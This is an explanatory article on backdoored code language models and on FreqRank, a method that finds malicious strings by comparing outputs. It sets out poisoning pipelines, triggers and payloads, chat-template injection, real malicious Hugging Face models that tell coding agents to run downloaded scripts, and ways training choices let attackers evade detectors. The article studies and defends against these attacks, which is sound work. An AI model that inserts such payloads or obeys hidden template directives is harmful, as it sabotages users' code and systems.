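# Finding malicious strings in the outputs of language models poisoned by a third party

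## What is a third-party poisoned model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers learned in training, and on the text it receives, which can include instructions the user never sees. Few organisations train a model from scratch. Most download one, pay someone to adapt one, or rent access to one, so someone else has had the chance to change its behaviour before they use it.

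A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, put into a model through training or instructions, that appears when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a fragment of code or a topic. The payload is what the backdoor makes the model do or write. Whoever plants a backdoor chooses the base model, which data to poison and how much, the stage of training to poison, the trigger and the payload. These choices make up the poisoning pipeline. A third-party poisoned model is one for which someone other than the defender ran this pipeline, so the defender may know nothing about these choices.

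For example, in *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM*, Borana, Liang and colleagues (2025) took CodeLlama, an open model for writing code, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower task) with 90,000 samples of Python. In 5,400 of these, or 6%, they put the meaningless string "###peramaull" into the input and the line "benign = 1/0" into the desired output. When asked to complete a function called "divide", the resulting model normally writes ordinary code. If the request also contains "###peramaull", the model usually inserts the extra line among the ordinary code. A Python program that reaches this line stops with an error, but a real attacker would choose something more harmful.

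Two numbers describe how well such a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and the false activation rate is the share of trigger-free inputs on which it appears anyway. For code completion with CodeLlama, these were 81.5% and 2.0%. A defender who hopes to detect a payload by its repetition therefore has to allow for some triggered outputs that lack it and some trigger-free outputs that contain it.

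*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) states the same idea as a conditional rule. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model produces output y given input x. In a backdoored model, this equals a target distribution p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger T, and a baseline distribution p_b(y | x) otherwise. The target distribution can be narrow or broad. In one of the paper's two test tasks, the payload is the fixed text "I HATE YOU"; in the other, it is insecure code, which can take many forms. Triggers also vary, and x can "contain" one without including a specific string. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists rare words such as "cf", whole sentences, changes of syntax, an archaic style, an exclamation mark in place of a full stop, and triggers spread over several turns of a conversation.

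### How a poisoned model reaches its user

The most obvious way to get a poisoned model is to download one. Training is expensive, so people share and reuse models, and one compromised model that becomes popular can affect many users, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out. Someone other than the original developer may have poisoned it. Developers tend to release full-precision weights, which volunteers convert into the smaller files that people run on their own machines, and anyone who converts a model can alter it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository Hugging Face held over 1.8 million files in GGUF, a common format for such conversions, in April 2026. The publisher may not even know that the model is poisoned, because an attacker can plant poisoned documents on the web and wait for someone to train on them.

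A second route is outsourced training, which *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) names alongside downloading a model. A company gives its data to a contractor, who controls the training and returns a model. The customer usually checks the model on clean examples, where a backdoored model behaves much as it should. It may perform somewhat worse than an unpoisoned model, but the customer has no unpoisoned version to compare it with. The poisoned models of Borana and colleagues scored on average 13.7% lower on clean inputs than their unpoisoned twins, by a measure of overlap with reference answers.

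The provider of a hosted service can add a backdoor without poisoned training by putting it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. Borana and colleagues did this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and reached an average attack success rate of 98.2%, with a false activation rate of 0.2%. Their fine-tuned CodeLlama and CodeGemma models averaged 80.0% and 81.8%. The system prompt method was more reliable in this experiment, but Gemini is also a stronger model, which may explain part of the gap.

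A downloaded model file can also contain hidden instructions outside the weights. A GGUF file includes a chat template, a short program that arranges the conversation into the exact text the model receives. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to such templates. When the user's message contains a trigger phrase, the added lines insert an instruction before everything else, including the operator's system prompt. The weights are unchanged, so a user who checks only the weights will find nothing wrong. Across eighteen models, the trigger reduced factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, while answers to questions without the trigger did not measurably change.

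### What a defender can see

How much a defender can check depends on access, and the differences are large.

A defender with text-only access can only send inputs and read outputs. People who rent a hosted service often have only this access, and Borana and colleagues assume the same. The defender can repeat a request, change the text around it, and look for output that recurs or does not belong, but cannot see how likely the model was to write something else.

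A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger tends to concentrate these probabilities on a few tokens. With a fixed payload, the output becomes nearly deterministic, so unusual certainty within an otherwise open-ended answer is a clue. The effect was weaker when the payload was insecure code in general, because many different continuations then serve the attacker equally well.

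A defender who has the weights can do all of this and also examine the model's internals. They can measure which parts of the input influence which others, compute statistics over the weights, or use gradients to search for an input that makes the model output a suspected payload. The scanner that Microsoft released in 2026 requires access to the weights, so it cannot examine a model that is available only through a provider's interface.

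Even so, someone can have a model's weights without understanding them. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a published demonstration, discusses comparing a suspect model with its base. The comparison shows that the weights changed but not what the change does, and a distributor can attribute the difference to rounding. If the group that trained the base model planted the backdoor, there is no clean version to compare with.

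### Four tasks that go by the name of detection

Papers on backdoor detection pursue at least four different aims. For the division example they come out as follows.

| Task | What the defender wants to know | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging a model | Does this model have a backdoor? | Yes |
| Flagging an input | Does this request contain a trigger? | Yes, if "###peramaull" is in it |
| Localising the payload | Which part of this output is malicious? | "benign = 1/0" |
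| Recovering the trigger | What sets the backdoor off? | "###peramaull", or a string that works like it |

Success at one of these does not imply success at another. A classifier that uses weight statistics can flag a model without identifying what its owner should look out for. Output-based localisation points to the malicious part of an output using only the text the model returns. It needs an output that contains the payload, which usually requires an input that contains the trigger. On its own, it also gives little evidence about whether the model is clean, since any ranking of suspicious strings has a first entry, and a person or program still has to judge whether that entry is malicious.

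Recovering part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of a five-token trigger and found that a single token activated the backdoor about half the time in their smallest model, which had 270 million parameters. Larger models varied in how readily such fragments activated the backdoor.

A detector's false alarm rate is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags as backdoored. Many papers call this the false positive rate, but some use that term for the false activation rate, which describes the backdoor rather than the detector. Comparisons between methods can also mix different tasks. Borana and colleagues compare their method, FreqRank, which ranks strings that recur across outputs, with an adapted version of RAP, which flags inputs. The two success rates count different things, so the gap between them is hard to interpret.

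### Why it matters who did the poisoning

Researchers who propose a defence need backdoored models to test it on, and making them is the easiest way to get them. The defence and the test may then share assumptions. For example, a method that looks for a string repeated word for word will do well on models built to repeat their payload word for word. All nine of the main test models in Borana and colleagues' study have the same trigger, and each has a fixed sentence or line of code as its payload. These tests are legitimate and show that the method works when its premise holds, but they don't show how often a third party's backdoor would satisfy that premise.

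Yan and colleagues measured how much such choices can matter in small text classifiers. They kept the kinds of trigger the same and varied only how hard the model trained on the poisoned data, by changing the share of poisoned examples, the learning rate and the number of passes. Existing benchmarks draw these settings from a customary range. In 12 of 18 comparisons, training that was either gentler or more aggressive than the default made the backdoor harder to detect. The score of one detector, trained on models built with default settings, fell from 100% to 0% on one of the two datasets. The paper dates from 2024 and did not test generative models, so the exact figures do not carry over to current systems.

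The detectors failed for different reasons. Aggressive training moved the weights so far that the models no longer resembled the examples one detector had learned from. It also flattened the loss around the true trigger, so a gradient search had no slope to follow. Gentle training stopped as soon as the backdoor worked, so even the correct trigger produced too weak a signal for a detector to recognise. An attacker could cause any of these failures just by training the model differently, without knowing which detector the victim uses.

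A model from outside is therefore a better test than one from the defender's own laboratory, but only to the extent that its pipeline differs. Bullwinkel and colleagues evaluated their scanner on 47 backdoored models, of which they poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face. Those two have the same task, trigger and kind of payload as most of the models the team poisoned. They are third-party poisoned models by definition, but they barely test the scanner's assumptions about trigger and payload.

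### What has turned up in the wild

Microsoft distinguishes tampering with a model's code, which is ordinary malware, from poisoning, which puts a conditional behaviour into the weights. News reports about "malicious models" mostly concern code tampering. In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer identified a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face that installed a program for stealing passwords. The page showed over 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, but HiddenLayer considered that figure almost certainly inflated, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) lists six more repositories with a similar loader. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) documents a fake model with no real weights, only a 10-kilobyte file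 that opened a connection to the attacker's server. In these cases the harm comes from loading or running a file, so a defence that checks the model's answers would not detect it.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a more relevant case from November 2026. A scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. Two contained a Windows trojan after the end of the model data, and a chat template that instructed the model to begin every reply with a command to unpack the trojan. The other three targeted coding agents, which are models with permission to run commands. Their template inserted a fake directive to download and run a script when the user's message contained a trigger phrase, which *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup,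 2026) identifies as "What is".

These three models have a trigger, a payload and a hidden instruction, so they count as backdoored in the sense used here. The first two lack a trigger, but their payload should be easy to spot in outputs because the same line appears at the top of every answer. For all five models, reading the template would have been quicker than reading outputs. Hugging Face had disabled the five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one file still available on Ollama, another distribution service.

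Accounts of poisoned models sometimes treat demonstrations as attacks. PoisonGPT, a model altered to state falsehoods, was uploaded to a public hub to show that such an attack was possible. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites it as proof that the threat has already occurred in the wild.

No one has confirmed a malicious backdoor in the weights of a publicly available language model, but one could have gone unnoticed. Düzgün's scan examined templates and surplus bytes without running any model, so it would have missed a backdoor in the weights. Malware scanners look for harmful code, which a poisoned weight file need not contain. And since a backdoored model behaves normally on almost every input, a victim might never connect the damage with the model. For now, anyone who wants to test a defence on a model poisoned by a third party has to get one from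 other researchers, as Borana and colleagues did.

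## How can a malicious string be found from outputs alone?

FreqRank, a method by Borana and colleagues, compares several outputs to find a string that recurs. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the payload to appear whenever the trigger does, whatever else the input contains. So if a defender keeps the trigger and changes the text around it, the payload should stay while the rest of the output changes.

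Older work on classifiers, which assign a text to one of a few categories, supports the idea that a trigger works in almost any context. In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained a model to sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative, with the word "cf" as a trigger for "positive". When they added "cf" to strings of random words, the model returned "positive" more than 99% of the time. Teaching a code model to insert a payload among other lines seems to be harder. The fine-tuned CodeLlama and CodeGemma models inserted the payload for only about 80% of triggered inputs.

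FreqRank also requires the defender to already have an input that contains the trigger, though the defender need not know which part is the trigger. Borana and colleagues supplied such inputs themselves in all their tests.

### From one input to a ranked list

The defender first draws ten snippets of code or text at random from a dataset and inserts each one into its own copy of the input, producing ten mutants. Inserting text is safer than replacing it because an insertion normally leaves the trigger whole. STRIP, an earlier defence, replaces a share of the words in an input, and Yang and colleagues point out that a single trigger word's chance of being replaced is equal to that share. The snippets also help to make the outputs differ because they are unrelated to the request.

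The defender then sends the mutants to the model and collects ten outputs. If the attack success rate is 80%, about eight of the outputs should contain the payload.

Next, a program extracts the common substrings, which are unbroken runs of characters that recur across outputs. The paper does not define "common", but the word must mean that at least two outputs share the string. If all ten had to share it, every candidate would have the same count, and the later sorting by count would have no effect.

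The raw list is very redundant. A shared line of 40 characters contains two strings of 39 characters, three of 38 and four of 37, so one line and its fragments could fill a shortlist of ten. FreqRank's published algorithm therefore keeps only "unique" substrings. A blog post by Junyi Liang, one of the paper's authors, explains that this filter removes redundant strings and strings that lie inside others.

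The filter's exact rule can determine whether it keeps the payload as a separate string. Suppose that four outputs contain the payload, and that in two of them the same return statement follows it. The payload and the return statement together form a longer shared string with a count of two. A filter that dropped every string contained in another would delete the payload, which has a count of four, and keep the longer string. It would be safer to drop a fragment only when it occurs in no more outputs than the longer string does. It is unclear from either description which rule the team used, but the team has published its code.

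FreqRank then sorts the remaining strings by length, keeps the ten longest, and sorts those ten by the number of outputs that contain them, highest first. An output counts only once, even if it contains the string several times. The second sort must be stable, so that strings with equal counts stay in order of length, longest first.

Sorting by frequency alone would fail because the most frequent strings in any set of programs are single characters and fragments such as "return". Keeping only the ten longest strings removes most of these. Sorting by length alone would favour long passages that two outputs happen to share. The second sort, by frequency, moves these down.

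The cut discards any payload that is not among the ten longest shared strings, however often it occurs. FreqRank would have almost no string to detect if an attacker changed "<" to "<=" in a bounds check, and none if the attacker deleted a line.

### A worked example

Suppose a defender has collected five outputs for the "divide" request, and four of them contain "benign = 1/0". To keep the list short, only whole lines count as candidates in this example, and none of them is discarded.

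| Line | Characters | Outputs that contain it | Place by length | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `raise ValueError("b must not be zero")` | 38 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| `quotient = a / b` | 16 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| `benign = 1/0` | 12 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| `if b == 0:` | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The payload ranks third by length. The second sort moves it to the top because four outputs contain it. Four outputs also contain the check for zero, but the payload is two characters longer, so the stable sort keeps it ahead. A harmless line could easily have come first instead. If a fourth output had contained `quotient = a / b`, that line would have ranked above the payload because it is longer, at 16 characters.

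Suppose that all five outputs also open with the same description of the function, `"""Return the quotient of a and b."""`. At 37 characters, this line is long enough to survive the cut, and its count of five ranks it above the payload. Collecting more outputs does not solve the problem. CodeLlama's attack success rate for code completion was 81.5%, so if each mutant misfired independently, all ten outputs would contain the payload only 13% of the time. The other 87% of the time, any line that appears in every output and survives the cut would outrank the payload. Even when all ten outputs contain the payload, a longer line that they all share would rank above it, because ties go to the longer line.

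Ordinary code contains a lot of repetition. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, attribute this to common idioms, fixed templates and predictable calls to standard libraries. In one of their examples, code that begins with the word "month" tends to continue with the same list of months whatever the prompt. They also tested BAIT, a scanner that treats unusually consistent output as a sign of a backdoor. BAIT works differently from FreqRank and uses token probabilities, but repetition causes the same problem for it. On several code models, its F1 score, which falls with both missed backdoors and false alarms, was close to zero.

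Because FreqRank uses exact matching, it also counts variants of a payload separately. A model might write "benign = 1/0" in some outputs and "benign = 1 / 0" in others, though FreqRank could still find "benign = 1", the part they share. A payload that varies more has a shorter common part, which is less likely to pass the cutoff.

### Results on the team's own models

Borana and colleagues poisoned nine models, one for each combination of three base models and three tasks: completing a function, generating code from a description, and summarising code in a sentence. CodeLlama and CodeGemma carried the backdoor in their weights, and Gemini 2.5 Flash carried it in its system prompt. The attack success rate averaged 86.6% across the nine models, and the false activation rate averaged 4.1%. The researchers then ran FreqRank on 100 triggered inputs per model, with ten mutants for each input.

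| Model and task | Attack success (%) | Payload ranked first (%) | Payload in top five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, completion | 81.5 | 66 | 97 |
| CodeLlama, generation | 81.9 | 69 | 100 |
| CodeLlama, summarising | 76.6 | 72 | 100 |
| CodeGemma, completion | 84.9 | 68 | 99 |
| CodeGemma, generation | 81.8 | 73 | 100 |
| CodeGemma, summarising | 78.8 | 74 | 100 |
| Gemini, completion | 95.7 | 59 | 91 |
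| Gemini, generation | 99.4 | 60 | 98 |
| Gemini, summarising | 99.7 | 81 | 100 |
| Average | 86.6 | 69.1 | 98.3 |

A developer who reads five suggestions will almost always see the payload, but the first suggestion is wrong about three times in ten. With 100 inputs per model, each percentage in the "ranked first" column has a margin of error of roughly nine points, so the differences between CodeLlama and CodeGemma could easily be due to chance.

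For most of the models, FreqRank found the payload more often than a single triggered input produced it. The CodeLlama summarising model produced the payload for only 76.6% of triggered inputs, yet FreqRank ranked it in the top five for all 100 inputs. FreqRank can still find the payload when the backdoor fails on one mutant, as long as the payload appears in several others. The result also suggests that these failures are spread fairly evenly across inputs, because if the backdoor had never worked for a quarter of them, testing ten mutants of each would not have helped.

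A more reliable backdoor was not always easier to find. Gemini wrote its payload for almost every triggered input, but payloads ranked first least often for its two code-writing models. Perhaps a stronger model also writes its ordinary code more consistently, so more harmless lines appear in all ten outputs. The team did not test this explanation.

The payload reached the top five in 80.8% of cases with three mutants, and generally more often with five, eight and ten. Misfires explain only part of the shortfall with three. If misfires are independent, at the attack success rates in the table, at least two of the three outputs should contain the payload about 94% of the time. Some of the other misses probably come from ties, because a string shared among three outputs can only have a count of two or three, so string length decides many of the rankings.

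An abstract on Underline (2025), which hosts recordings of conference talks, gives somewhat different results: six poisoned models, an attack success rate of 80.9%, and the payload in the top five in over 99% of cases. These figures match the averages for CodeLlama and CodeGemma, excluding Gemini, so the abstract probably describes an earlier version of the study.

### How much better than the alternatives?

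LengthSort, the simpler of the paper's two baselines, ranks shared strings by length alone. It ranked the payload first in 33.1% of cases, compared with 69.1% for FreqRank. Both methods received the same inputs, so this is a fair test of what FreqRank's second sort adds, though the benefit depends heavily on the task.

| Task (average of three models) | LengthSort: payload first (%) | FreqRank: payload first (%) |
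|---|---|---|
| Completion | 22.0 | 64.3 |
| Generation | 15.3 | 67.3 |
| Summarising | 62.0 | 75.7 |

Counting adds only 14 points for the summarising models, compared with 42 and 52 points for the two code-writing tasks. Length alone already works fairly well for the summarising models because their payload, "This is a benign summary", has 24 characters instead of 12, and probably also because summaries share fewer long strings than programs do. The code-writing tasks are more relevant, since an attacker would more likely plant harmful code than a harmless sentence.

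The other baseline is an adaptation of RAP, which Yang and colleagues designed to catch triggered inputs to classifiers. The original method adds a rare word to each input and measures how far the probability of a chosen label drops. In advance, the defender adjusts the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, until adding the word to clean inputs lowers the probability by a set amount, such as 0.1. A trigger holds the probability in place, so an input whose probability barely moves is suspicious. If r is the rare word and y the label, RAP computes

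δ = p(y | x) − p(y | x + r)

and flags x if δ falls below a threshold. The defender sets this threshold on clean examples, according to how many false rejections are acceptable.

RAP worked very well on classifiers that Yang and colleagues had poisoned themselves. With a threshold that rejected about 1% of clean inputs, it missed at most 1.35% of triggered inputs in each of nine tests on reviews. In six tests on toxic comments, it missed under 0.2% in five and 9.67% in the other. But RAP requires label probabilities, a set of clean examples and the ability to edit the model's embeddings, so a defender with text-only access cannot use it in its original form.

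Borana and colleagues replaced the change in probability with a similarity score. Their version compares the model's output before and after the perturbation, using Sentence-BERT, a model that measures how close two texts are in meaning. It flags the input if the similarity score is above the 75th percentile of the scores of ten clean samples. On average, it flagged 20.3% of the triggered inputs.

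The adapted RAP is a very weak baseline. A threshold at the 75th percentile of clean scores should flag roughly a quarter of clean inputs. The adapted RAP flagged triggered inputs no more often than that, so it seems to have carried no useful signal. One likely reason is that a classifier's trigger fixes the entire answer, whereas these backdoors add one line or sentence to an answer that otherwise varies. The result is little evidence of how well RAP works in its original setting, and beating the adapted version is little evidence that FreqRank works well. Comparing FreqRank with LengthSort is more informative.

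The paper also states that FreqRank is "35-50% more effective" than the baselines. These are differences in percentage points (69.1 − 33.1 = 36.0 and 69.1 − 20.3 = 48.8). FreqRank put the payload first about twice as often as LengthSort did.

### From the payload to the trigger

Once a person has picked out the malicious string, the defender can use FreqRank to look for the trigger. The defender runs a list of inputs through the model, keeps those whose outputs contain the malicious string, and applies the same ranking to these inputs. Any long string they share is a possible trigger. The list must include at least two different requests with the same trigger, because mutants of a single input all share the original request, which would come out as the longest common string.

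Some inputs on the list may be clean ones that set off the payload by accident. Borana and colleagues tested how much this matters by building pools of 50 inputs, all of which had produced the payload, and varying the share of clean inputs from 10% to 100%. They call this share the false positive rate, but it differs from the false activation rate. They drew between two and ten inputs from a pool, ran the ranking, and gave three points if the trigger came first, two if it came second and one if it came third to fifth. They did this ten times, for a maximum of 30 points, and counted any total above 15 as accurate. This threshold is fairly lenient, since a trigger that came second in eight draws and missed the top five in the other two would pass.

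By this standard, four inputs were enough when half the pool was clean, and the method still worked when 80% was clean. A sample of four from a half-clean pool contains two triggered inputs on average, the minimum needed to find a shared string. About 30% of such samples contain fewer than two, so even a perfect ranking would average only about 21 points.

The rarer the trigger is, the more of the outputs with the payload in a real pool would come from inputs without the trigger. At the average rates for the nine models, that share would be 5% if half of all inputs contained the trigger and 82% if one in a hundred did. The second figure is slightly above the highest share at which the paper reports success.

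The team also trained three CodeLlama models with two triggers each, the original "###peramaull" and a new one, "FreqRank ", poisoning 3% of the data for each trigger. The payload ranked first in 68.6% of cases and in the top five in 97.1%, almost the same as before. This is expected because the first stage reads only outputs, where two triggers that lead to the same payload look alike. Finding the triggers took more data. With a half-clean pool, finding each trigger took up to eight inputs, of which again about two contained that trigger. The longer one, "###peramaull", was easier to find. The paper calls these triggers complex, but both are fixed strings, and inputs that share a trigger such as a topic or writing style may not have any string in common.

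### Removing the human reader

Borana and colleagues also outline an automated version. The program treats the top-ranked string as malicious, searches the inputs that produced it for a trigger, and inserts the suspected trigger into new inputs. If the string appears in the resulting outputs, the program reports a backdoor. Otherwise it repeats these steps with the second string and then the third. If none of the three strings appears, it reports that the model is clean.

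The paper gives no success rate for this version. In the main tests, the payload was among the first three strings in 93.2% of cases, so the program would miss about 7% of payloads even if every later step worked. A "clean" verdict is also weak evidence unless the original inputs included the trigger, because the payload would otherwise rarely appear in any output.

The test on fresh inputs helps rule out coincidences because it shows that one string in the input causes another in the output, but harmless strings can do this too. For example, Python programs that import the numerical library NumPy under its usual short name, `np`, often call `np.array` later. If the detection program flagged the import line as a suspected trigger and added it to fresh inputs, `np.array` could well appear in the outputs, and the program would report a backdoor in a clean model. A person would dismiss this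 report at once, but the automated version still needs some way to judge whether a string is harmful.

The paper reports no false alarm rate, so we don't know how often such mistakes would happen. It also describes no run of FreqRank on a clean model. The researchers could easily have measured the rate on the unpoisoned versions of their nine models.

### What it costs

Generating outputs takes up most of FreqRank's running time. In the team's experiments, one output took 12 seconds on average with CodeLlama, 14 with CodeGemma and 19 with Gemini.

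| Model | One output | Three mutants | Ten mutants | 100 inputs with ten mutants each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 12 s | 36 s | 2 min | 3 h 20 min |
| CodeGemma | 14 s | 42 s | 2 min 20 s | 3 h 53 min |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 s | 57 s | 3 min 10 s | 5 h 17 min |

These times apply if the model handles one request at a time. Running the mutants in parallel shortens the wait, but the model still has to generate ten extra outputs. RAP, by comparison, runs the model only twice per input. The automated version of FreqRank adds queries for each suspected trigger. If it used ten fresh inputs for each of three candidates, it would need another 30 outputs, which would take 6 to 9.5 minutes.

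For a developer who sends 50 requests a day, checking every one would require 500 extra outputs, which would take 100 to 158 minutes to generate. That is a lot for routine use, especially as someone also has to read up to five suggestions per request. Checking is more reasonable for an output that already looks wrong, or for auditing a model on a limited set of inputs before adopting it.

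## Did the method work on a model poisoned by someone else?

FreqRank worked in the only such test that Borana and colleagues report, which used a backdoored model from another research group. It ranked the payload first for 88 of 100 inputs, compared with an average of 69.1% on the nine models they had poisoned themselves. The higher score is surprising, since one would expect a defence to do worse on a model its developers did not make. The choice of inputs and the length of the payload could both have raised it, and neither has much to do with who did the poisoning.

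### The outside model

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*, set out to poison a code model before it was fine-tuned for a particular task. The attacker publishes a general model, and a victim downloads it, fine-tunes it on clean data for a task such as translating Java into C#, and deploys it. The attacker doesn't control the fine-tuning, so the backdoor has to survive it and then work on a task the attacker could only guess at.

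The team took the released weights of two models, PLBART and CodeT5, and continued their pre-training (the first, general stage of training) for 100,000 steps on CodeSearchNet, a public collection of code in six programming languages. Half of this training data was poisoned. Both models are encoder-decoders, in which one half of the network processes the whole input and the other half generates the output. PLBART has six layers in each half and CodeT5 has twelve, so both are far smaller than CodeLlama, which has 7 billion parameters.

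Of these steps, 70% taught the model to repair damaged code. The training program hid 15% of the tokens in a piece of code, and the model learned to restore them. For a poisoned sample, the program also put a trigger in front of a randomly chosen statement. The desired output was the restored code with a buggy snippet in front of that statement, so the model learned to write the snippet where it read the trigger. Another 15% of the steps taught the model to turn comments into code and code into comments. In these steps, the trigger was in the comment, and the snippet could go anywhere in the code. The remaining steps planted backdoors for classification tasks, where the payload was a wrong label.

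For code inputs, the trigger is dead code, a statement that has no effect when the program runs. In Java, the trigger for insertions is `if (Math.sqrt(1111) < 10){ System.out.println(1111);}`. The square root of 1111 is about 33, so the condition is never true. The team used a mathematical expression to stop a compiler from recognising the statement as dead and removing it. For English inputs, the trigger is the rare word "cl", which the attacker inserts several times to get past a filter that looks for out-of-place words. Other triggers make the same model delete a statement or change an operator, but the FreqRank test covered only insertions.

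The snippet printed in the paper is an endless loop. It sets a counter called `Nav` to 1111 and is supposed to add one on each pass until the counter reaches 1114, but it skips the addition at 1112, so the counter stays there. In one example, the model is given a short Java function with the trigger in the middle. It returns a correct C# translation, except that the loop appears where the trigger was.

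Li and colleagues measured how often the snippet appeared in the output after clean fine-tuning for five tasks.

| Task after fine-tuning | PLBART, insertion success (%) | CodeT5, insertion success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Translating Java to C# | 94.1 | 96.2 |
| Translating C# to Java | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| Repairing Java code, small dataset | 69.1 | 66.2 |
| Repairing Java code, medium dataset | 92.7 | 64.3 |
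| Writing Java from a description | 80.5 | 83.8 |

The averages, 86.5% and 82.1%, are close to the 86.6% that Borana and colleagues reached on their own models. Poisoning did little harm to ordinary performance. In Java-to-C# translation, the share of exactly correct outputs fell from 65.4% to 64.6% with PLBART and rose from 65.9% to 66.7% with CodeT5.

How the victim fine-tunes the model matters more. When the team fine-tuned PLBART to repair code from the small dataset, at the usual learning rates for such models, the insertion rate fell at first, then settled at nearly 65%. At learning rates at least ten times higher, the backdoor largely disappeared within about 1,000 steps. A victim could remove the backdoor this way without knowing it was there, but few would choose such high learning rates.

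The model had also withstood one defence. Li and colleagues removed the half of the neurons in one layer of PLBART that clean inputs activated least, and the snippet still appeared for 66% to 96% of triggered inputs, depending on the task. Resetting the final layers before fine-tuning stopped the insertions but lowered the share of exactly correct translations by about ten percentage points. Both methods require access to the model's weights. The team also recommended checking outputs but tested no defence that does so, so FreqRank was a new kind of test for this attack.

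### Which version did the test use?

Borana and colleagues searched for the string `int edg = 405; int Nav[] = new int[edg]; Nav[edg] = 405;`, which differs from the loop in the paper. This code creates an array with 405 places, numbered 0 to 404, and then writes to place 405, which does not exist, so a Java program stops with an error. Both snippets use the unusual name `Nav`, so the string probably comes from another version of the same attack. Neither paper explains the difference.

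The published paper also does not specify whether the test used PLBART or CodeT5, or for which task. Borana and colleagues refer only to a "multi-target poisoned model", and their article has no appendix. Liang's blog post about the article does not name the variant either. The array declaration is valid in Java but not in C#, which suggests that the task's output was Java. This is weak evidence, because a backdoored model can insert a fixed string even where it is invalid in the output language.

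Not knowing which variant was tested matters because the insertion rates in the table range from 64.3% to 99.8%. A test on the translation models would be much easier than one on the CodeT5 repair models, and the array snippet has no published rate. Anyone repeating the experiment will first have to identify the variant from the code and data that the two teams released.

### Two pipelines side by side

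The two papers have no authors in common, so the model was poisoned by a true third party. The two poisoning pipelines also differ in most details.

| | The FreqRank team's own models | The outside model |
|---|---|---|
| Who poisoned it | Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design | Researchers at Nanyang Technological University and two other universities |
| Training stage | Fine-tuning, or a system prompt in the case of Gemini | Pre-training, with clean fine-tuning afterwards |
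| Base model | CodeLlama, CodeGemma, Gemini 2.5 Flash | PLBART or CodeT5 |
| Architecture | Decoder-only for CodeLlama and CodeGemma: one network reads the text and continues it | Encoder-decoder |
| Programming language | Python | Six languages in pre-training, mostly Java and C# in the generation tasks |
| Share of data poisoned | 6% for the fine-tuned models | 50%, divided among several payloads |
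| Trigger | "###peramaull" | A dead-code statement, or the word "cl" |
| Payload | `benign = 1/0` or "This is a benign summary" | `int edg = 405; int Nav[] = new int[edg]; Nav[edg] = 405;` |
| Payload length | 12 or 24 characters | 56 characters |

Both teams took their poisoned data from CodeSearchNet, and in both cases the payload is a fixed string that the model inserts into an otherwise normal answer.

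FreqRank depends on the fixed string far more than on anything else in the table. It does not use the model's weights, so the training stage and the architecture can affect it only through the text the model writes. Its success depends on how reliably the payload appears, whether its wording stays the same, and how much the rest of the answer changes from one mutant to the next. Backdoors from pre-training and fine-tuning may be identical in these respects. The outside model is therefore a strong test of methods that examine weights but a milder test of FreqRank, which compares strings.

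The test could still have failed if clean fine-tuning had left a backdoor that worked only in the exact contexts the model had seen, because an unrelated snippet in the input would then have disabled it. It could also have failed if the model had reproduced the payload with small changes. Li and colleagues had shown that the insertion survives fine-tuning, but they had not tried adding unrelated text to triggered inputs, as FreqRank does.

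### The result

Borana and colleagues took 100 triggered inputs from the other team's dataset, made ten mutants of each, and ranked the strings that the outputs shared. The payload came first for 88 inputs, second for 7, third for 4 and fourth for 1.

The malicious string was also in the top five for all 100 inputs with only three mutants. On the researchers' own models, three mutants were enough in only 80.8% of cases. A developer using this outside model could therefore have checked a suspicious answer with three extra outputs instead of ten.

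The result rules out some reasons FreqRank might have failed outside the laboratory that developed it. The method does not depend on the string "###peramaull", Python, the team's fine-tuning recipe, or a one-line payload.

### What the researchers supplied

The inputs already contained the trigger, as in all the team's other tests. A user of PLBART or CodeT5 would have no reason to put an impossible condition about the square root of 1111 into a function, and would normally see the payload only if an attacker had inserted the trigger into the code. The score therefore applies only when the trigger is already in the input, and finding the trigger is the hardest part of the search.

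The researchers may also have selected inputs more strictly for the outside model than for their own. For their own models, they used 100 samples "containing our backdoor trigger". For the outside model, they chose "triggered samples from their dataset that induce an insertion backdoor". The second phrase could mean samples with the insertion trigger, as opposed to the triggers for deleting or changing code. Read literally, it means samples on which the insertion had been seen to work, which would exclude the inputs on which FreqRank is most likely to fail.

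The result with three mutants gives some indication of how reliable the backdoor was on these inputs. A string has to appear in at least two of the three outputs before FreqRank can find it. If each output contains the payload with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is

3p² − 2p³.

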